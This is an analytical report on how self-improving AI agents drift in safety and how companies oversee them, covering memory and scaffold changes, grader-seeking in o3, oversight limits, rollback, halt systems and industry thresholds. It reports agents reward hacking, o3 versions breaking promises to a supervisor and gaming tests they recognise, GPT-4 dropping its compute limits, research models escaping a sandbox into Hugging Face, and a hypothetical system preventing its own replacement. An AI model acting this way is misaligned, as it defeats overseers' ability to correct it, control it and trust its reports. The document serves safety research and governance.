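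After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming tasks, an apparently harmless workflow generated three answers and then combined them or picked the best. This final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

The tools figure is weaker evidence of drift. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent built a tool for unpacking archives, then used it on an archive that might contain a malicious file path. The experiment shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but it doesn't show that reusing tools made them less safe than writing new code each time.

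### Why harmless experience can weaken refusals

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless web browsing or household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than before. With notes from ReasoningBank, for example, GPT-4o's compliance rate on one web benchmark rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 22 per cent.

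A longer prompt can affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 per cent and Claude's 17, almost the same as without notes. The content of the notes therefore seems to have caused most of the increase. In cases that had gone from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that the notes mostly explained how to get things done. For example, a note about opening a cupboard and placing an object inside is harmless, but it contains no advice on when to stop.

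Notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. A system that accepted changes based only on refusals could therefore become useless while its safety score rose.

### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tested a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. One copy of the assistant could revise its instructions, memory or tools during early tasks, while the other stayed the same. Both then attempted tasks that they could complete safely.

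One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default. Others turned a shortcut that made sense for one task into a rule for all future tasks. For example, an assistant that has learned to combine every record about an appointment could later send medical details to an employer.

In the paper, a program searched for tests in which the unchanged agent was safe and the changed agent failed. Across 720 tests found this way, the changed agents behaved unsafely in 43.9 per cent and the unchanged agents in none. Because the program chose the tests for this difference, the figures don't estimate how often self-change causes harm. The comparison is fairer across all the candidate tasks that the program tried, though these also came from a search for failures. The changed agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the unchanged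 agents in 833 (24 per cent).

The changes also helped in many cases. Only the unchanged twin failed in 242 of the candidate tasks, compared with 514 in which only the changed agent failed. In the 720 selected tests, the changed agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged ones. Das and colleagues conclude that self-improvement doesn't have to make agents less safe, but that current agents often fail to stay safe as they improve.

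### Do the losses build up steadily?

The evidence closest to steady compounding comes from training that updates a model's weights. Shao and colleagues trained two small models on tasks the models generated for themselves, and tested their safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually in both.

The pattern was different for memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds bring good ratings. Each check used only 10 test queries, so the size of the drop in safety is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

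In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in a longer experiment safety was still declining after 800 steps. A constant one per cent loss of safety per change would not produce the early jump or the plateau.

Losses may not be independent either. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents kept to their assigned goals in a simulated stock-trading job. Recent models mostly resisted pressure to abandon a goal, but they could still drift when they continued from the record of an agent that had already drifted. A successor that reads its predecessor's notes could inherit the predecessor's mistakes in the same way.

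Some values are also more durable than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were much more reluctant to give up security or privacy. An average safety score could hide this difference. An agent might therefore keep its strongest values through many changes while gradually dropping instructions that conflict with them.

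### How much can repairs restore?

Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of what it had lost. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step raised refusals from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent, again recovering about a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training made one of the self-trained models safer, but not as safe as it had been originally.

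Even partial repairs make a large difference if people repeat them. Suppose each change still removes one per cent of the remaining safe behaviour, but after every 10 changes a repair restores a quarter of everything lost so far. Safe behaviour would then settle into a cycle between about 70 and 78 per cent of its original level instead of falling towards zero. In practice, later repairs might work less well than earlier ones.

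Catching the losses before they accumulate would be better. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring drift during each improvement cycle, with limits set from earlier measurements, and penalizing violations of safety constraints. This addresses the assumption that nothing repairs the damage, but it can protect only the properties its designers thought to measure.

### A case where reward hacking fell

AIDE², the system that rewrote a research agent's code, produced an encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that trained real neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had seemed faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speedup in these programs.

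The original agent did this in 55 per cent of 38 cases. The rate fell to 39 per cent for the version accepted at step 47 and 32 per cent for the one from step 85. The rate was also 39 per cent for the agent built by Weco AI's engineers. The rewrites were chosen without using kernel tasks, and the grade did not measure reward hacking.

The grade may still have favoured honest solutions indirectly. It came from data that the research agent couldn't see, so a rewrite that encouraged tricks specific to the visible data would tend to score worse. The final agent's prompts also included a reminder to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would determine the score. That reminder might explain much of the fall, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which changes were responsible.

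The test had only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over the human-built one amounts to about three kernels. The definition of reward hacking also includes kernels that are only fragile, even if the agent didn't exploit the speed test. Still, the result is good evidence that selecting for one score doesn't always make an agent more inclined to game others.

### Training that favours the grader

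Training the weights against an automatic grader may have the opposite effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its users and developers wanted, or what it believed the grader would reward.

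These usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task.

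| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

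Højmark and colleagues also used harmless conflicts, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but much less certain in two other sets.

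People ran this training, so it isn't an example of a model improving itself. But a system that repeatedly trains its own weights against an automatic grader would face similar pressure. The figures also don't show how often current products would break a promise, because o3 is an older model and this version had no safety training.

### What tests can and cannot catch

A hidden test can catch a change that only improves the visible score. AIDE² used a hidden grade to reject rewrites that had beaten the current version on public data. But a hidden test of programming ability measures only that ability, so Shao and colleagues' coding agent could have passed one with a better score than before even though its refusal rate had fallen by almost half.

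A separate safety test can detect that loss if it includes the right requests. Small losses are much harder to detect. A standard comparison needs about 1,800 test cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 99 to 98 per cent safe behaviour. If the system compares each successor only with the version before it, it could accept 100 small losses without detecting any.

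Comparing each successor with the original makes gradual drift much easier to detect. If an agent lost one per cent of its remaining safe behaviour with each change, it would keep only 82 per cent of the original after 20 changes, and a test with a few hundred cases would easily reveal the difference. Das and colleagues' unchanged twin allows this kind of comparison.

Tests can still miss sudden changes and rare failures. A check at round 50 would have missed the refund agent's collapse at round 60. An agent that fails one time in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 300 independent tests. Tests can also miss a rule that is harmless in every situation they cover but dangerous in another, such as a rule to combine all of a user's records.

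If the system uses the safety score to choose its successors, the score becomes another target. A model whose goal is the grader's approval can then do well on the safety test for the same reason it does well on any other test. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can get the same score as one that shares its developers' aims, and may behave differently only when it predicts that no one is grading it. Some models in their study identified a choice between the grader and the user as a test, and chose the user because they predicted that the test would reward that answer.

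Changing what a model believes about its grader can help tell the two apart, but it takes a lot of work. The coding-style experiments alone required 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3. A developer could do this for a few major versions of a model, but could hardly do it after every change a self-improving system makes.

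## How can people oversee a system that keeps changing?

A person who approves a program approves only the version they examined. Suppose an engineer reads the coding agent's whole scaffold on Monday morning, finds nothing wrong, and lets the agent keep improving itself. If the agent accepts five changes a day, by Friday evening it will be running a program 25 changes away from the one the engineer approved.

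Approving each change separately helps, but changes can interact. For example, one edit might make the agent delete temporary files sooner, which is harmless until another edit moves customers' backups into the temporary folder. If the two edits go to different reviewers on the same day, neither reviewer sees the other's edit. Testing the combined version catches the problem only if a test covers the backups.

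### More changes than anyone can read

If a company runs 20 copies of the agent and each proposes a change to the shared scaffold every half hour, they will produce 960 proposals a day. A careful reviewer who needs 15 minutes per change and can concentrate for six hours a day will read 24 of them, so reading them all would take 40 reviewers.

A reviewer who picks 24 of 960 proposals at random sees 2.5 per cent of them. If 10 of the 960 are harmful, the reviewer has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A program could instead choose which proposals the reviewer reads. If it flags nine of the ten harmful proposals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the reviewer gets about 57, more than twice the 24 that one person can read in a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1.6 per cent for one person to read all the flagged proposals in a working day.

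However, people only need to review the proposals that pass their tests. AIDE², the system that rewrote a research agent, accepted 7 of 99 rewrites. At that rate, 68 of the 960 proposals would need review, which would take three reviewers. So human review of scaffold changes on this scale is expensive but feasible.

Human oversight looks much less feasible once a laboratory has automated its research. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average less than 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which Lermen takes to be rising 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would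 reach about a million to one by 2030. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, it would still reach almost 400,000 to one.

People would then have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. At a compression ratio of 10,000 to one, a summary of a 100,000-word novel is ten words long. Lermen argues that the compression has to keep increasing, so reviewers will see less and less of what the agents do. They may also stop double-checking, as people tend to do when a competent automatic process gets the first few rounds right.

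I think the ratio overstates the difficulty. The director of a large laboratory doesn't read everything the staff write, and much of what agents produce is repetitive logs and abandoned attempts. A director can manage with short reports if they are honest and cite the evidence, so that anything odd can be checked. The harder problem is whether people can trust the system that writes the reports. Lermen points out that alignment researchers are still trying to build a reliable automated overseer, and expects automation to speed up alignment research less than capabilities work, which is easier to score.

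Many proposed overseers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

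Anthropic has said that human review may become the bottleneck as AI does more of the work. A company could then accept the slower pace, hire more reviewers, or review less. Most designs for safer self-improvement are meant to reduce the danger of reviewing less.

### Controls the system can't edit

The most basic precaution is to keep the evaluator and the system's permissions where the system can't change them. For the coding agent, the tests could run on a separate machine that the agent has no password for. The agent would submit a new version and get back a score. The company could also block the agent's network account from deleting customers' files, whatever instructions its scaffold contains.

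Rules written into the agent's own code are much weaker than limits enforced from outside it. In the STOP experiments, GPT-4 often dropped the limits on computation when it rewrote the improver, and Lenat had to prevent EURISKO from modifying a layer of its own code. A time limit enforced by the operating system still applies if a rewrite leaves it out.

The drawback of this separation is that the evaluator no longer improves along with the system. A person has to update the tests when the agent solves nearly all of them or when one turns out to be wrong. The agent can suggest new tests, but someone else has to check and install them. The separation also doesn't prevent reward hacking, since an agent that can't edit its score can still raise it in ways the designers didn't intend.

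### Undoing changes and limiting their number

The system should also save every version, so that people can go back to an earlier one. A useful copy includes the code, memory, weights and permissions together, because old code may misread notes that a newer version wrote. Saved versions also help people find where a fault began. If one of 100 changes introduced a fault that stayed in every later version, an engineer can find that change in about seven tests by testing the middle version, ruling out half the changes, and repeating.

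Rollback restores an earlier version of the system but doesn't undo what the system did. Any emails it sent stay sent, and another model trained on its output keeps what it learned. Lermen also warns that a misaligned system far more capable than people might prevent its own replacement, so reverting, retraining and pausing may all stop working. That risk is a reason to practise rollback early and use it at the first clear sign of trouble, although today's coding agents don't pose it.

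A limit on the number of changes per cycle keeps too many untested changes from accumulating. Suppose a full safety test takes four hours, and the system must stop and pass one after every 10 accepted changes. It can then accept at most 60 changes a day, however fast it writes them. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent suddenly became less safe after dozens of stable rounds, and a rule like this would have let it run for at most nine more rounds before the next test. But such a limit doesn't restrict how much damage one change can do, since a single edit can remove the step that asks permission before deleting files.

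### Choosing what a person must approve

Suppose one cycle of improvement takes two hours, and a person needs another 22 hours to get to a change and approve it. If every change needs approval, the loop runs once a day instead of 12 times. If only one change in 20 needs it, the average cycle takes 3.1 hours and the loop runs nearly eight times a day. Choosing carefully which changes to review therefore keeps most of the speed.

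The obvious candidates for human review are changes to permissions, the improver, the rule for accepting changes and safety instructions, and any new training of the weights. A program can recognise most of these by which files they change.

Reviewers can miss harmful changes because these don't always look relevant to safety. A reviewer might classify the overgeneralised shortcuts from the SEABench tests as efficiency changes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each note was harmless on its own, so approving notes one at a time would probably have missed their combined effect, which only a test of the whole agent could find.

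### Auditing the scaffold as well as the model

AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that company policies mostly schedule a new assessment after a training event, such as a finished training run or a large increase in computing power. A system can rewrite its scaffold around a frozen model without any such event. The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its gains this way.

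One proposal is for auditors to also track whether the agent's scaffold is expanding. An auditor could order new tests when the agent gains a new kind of tool, even if its weights haven't changed. Some of these tests would be unnecessary, because a growing scaffold may still bring smaller and smaller gains.

Their argument depends on the hypothesis that a new scaffold can extend what a frozen model is able to do, and they admit that they haven't run the experiment that would test it. It would put one model through four scaffolds:

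1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can write its own tools and keep them for later rounds.

For each scaffold, the researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the hypothesis is right, this share should rise from one scaffold to the next, and it could rise further during a run with the fourth. If the share stays flat, the scaffolds only help the model reach the same solutions sooner, and an audit of the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks.

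Even with that result, there would still be good reason to audit scaffolds. An agent that reaches the same solutions sooner and more reliably can still be more dangerous, and the studies of drift found safety losses in agents whose weights had not changed. The experiment would be more useful for deciding how often to audit than whether to, since a company that ran a full assessment after every new tool might never finish one before the next was due.

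### Company thresholds for AI-driven research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat AI that does AI research as a separate danger, but their policies define the danger differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of that would be a superhuman research agent, or several months in which OpenAI produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

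Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The 2025 edition also had two levels for AI's ability to advance AI development. At the first, AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. At the second, AI can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now at version 3.4, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company compared its own research acceleration with a doubling of speed.

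A threshold based on a model's abilities can give a warning before anyone uses the model for research. A threshold based on the speed of research gives a warning only after research has sped up, and even then the speedup is hard to measure. But it captures everything that affects the pace, including scaffolds and the number of agents, which a test of the model alone could miss.

Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes OpenAI's framework as a voluntary commitment, although the EU's AI Act obliges frontier developers to have such a policy. According to the article, the framework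 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in another risk category, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company wrote stricter security rules and let work on Astra continue where it met them, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. The company was also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

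### The dispute over Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

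These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement is about how certain a company must be before it acts on a warning. Brinsa notes that the private version of the report treated a figure above two as plausible but less likely than one below two. If Anthropic needs to act only when it has probably crossed the threshold, it could reasonably wait. If it must act unless it can rule out a crossing, it already had to act. The second rule seems better suited to an early warning, since a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while missing a real crossing could do much more harm.

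Anthropic and METR also used different baselines. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's main estimate, about a doubling, compares recent progress with an earlier period. People were already using some AI in that period, and things other than AI have changed since. The same company could therefore show more than a doubling on one measure and less than a doubling on the other. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

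It was also the second time METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion without fully accepting the argument for it. METR had doubts about the staff survey, and had also criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it completely.

METR published its verdict on the July models after 113 days. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that even the one-month gap between the cut-off date and publication now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. A careful review of one version is still a useful check on the company's methods, but it can't establish whether the current version is safe.

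### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

In July 2026 OpenAI research models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. Under a rule introduced after the incident, if the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

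OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. A company with a fixed supply of chips could therefore run about 17 per cent less work if it did this monitoring. That is a real burden, but a far smaller one than having a person approve every step.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a second incident, in which an agent in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the August rule, staff should have paused the job much sooner. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent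 layers of protection.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which appeared on 18 November, describes the company's current controls. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researchers' programs have no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier models in research also stop producing output. This design follows the principle of keeping controls out of reach of the system being controlled.

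In 35 seconds, Lermen's 10,000 agents could write 350 million tokens. Even so, the switch is fast compared with the two and a half hours in September, and the main risk now is a delay in deciding to use it. OpenAI's monitoring removes that decision in one case by automatically stopping a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stops are easiest to justify for events like this, which are clearly defined and have no legitimate reason to occur. They are harder to justify for a gradual change in an agent's goals, which gives no such clear signal.

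OpenAI isolates its models most strictly during research. A model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it in their everyday work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Recursive self-improvement is also most likely at this stage, because a model has to work on the company's code to help build its successor. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring than on isolation.

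In September the company also called for written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as an ideal to work towards. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. Safety cases could help with the problem that approval of one version of a model expires when the model changes. A training run produces many versions, so its safety case has to show that the monitoring and the halt system would catch a bad one. Approval on that basis can last as long as the process stays the same.

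### Outside assessors and the law

Until recently, outside reviewers mostly worked from what a company chose to send them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change.

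In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

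Assessors inside a company can follow a system as it changes, instead of reviewing a version that is months old. They can also compare the company's public statements with its internal ones, as METR did with the two versions of the risk report. But they need the company's permission to be there, and the public doesn't see everything they see, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR study of acceleration showed. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let Congress see the evidence without the company's permission.

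So far, the law mainly requires companies to have a safety policy and report on it. CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that require AI developers to adopt plans for reducing risk. The Illinois bill also requires them to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and to have an outside auditor check their security safeguards every year.

Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That is a long interval for a system that rewrites itself. At the pace of AIDE²'s main run, such a system would try about 2,250 rewrites in six months and accept about 160. But OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk.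 The second condition could cover a major change to the scaffold, depending on how regulators interpret "integrations".

Legal definitions can also leave scaffolds out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, relies on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike its Preparedness Framework. A threshold based on training computation can identify a powerful model when a company trains it, but can't detect later gains in capability that come from rewriting the code around the model.

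OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Until Congress passes them, it supports state laws, including California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Rules based on capabilities would fit self-improving systems better, provided they require tests of the whole agent and not only its model.

### Should companies slow down together?

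A company that slows down to review its changes risks falling behind one that doesn't. In the earlier example, approving every change made the loop 12 times slower, and few companies would accept that if their rivals skipped the reviews. If they all followed the same rule, they would all slow down without any of them falling behind. Lermen's argument adds some urgency, because if progress accelerates, people will have less time to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

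Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Both companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing", but Axios observed in August that neither was stopping. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own development was speeding up despite Amodei's appeal. His critics can call that hypocrisy, but it is also what we would expect if no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

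One argument against a general pause is that good safeguards make it unnecessary. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI, and companies or countries that didn't take part could use the time to catch up. If the participants kept buying chips during the pause, progress could be even faster afterwards.

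OpenAI has since proposed a narrower measure than a pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the website ai-today.org, describes a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI hasn't specified the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

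It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. That would make it harder to hide a more capable model, but a frozen model's perplexity stays the same however much its scaffold improves. An agreement would therefore also need tests of complete agents, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

Each company would also need to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. The most useful evidence about a company's pace is also what it least wants competitors to see, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. An outside assessor could check the evidence at each company and tell the others only whether it had complied. METR already has staff with access at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could try this with these two leading developers if both let it report on compliance.
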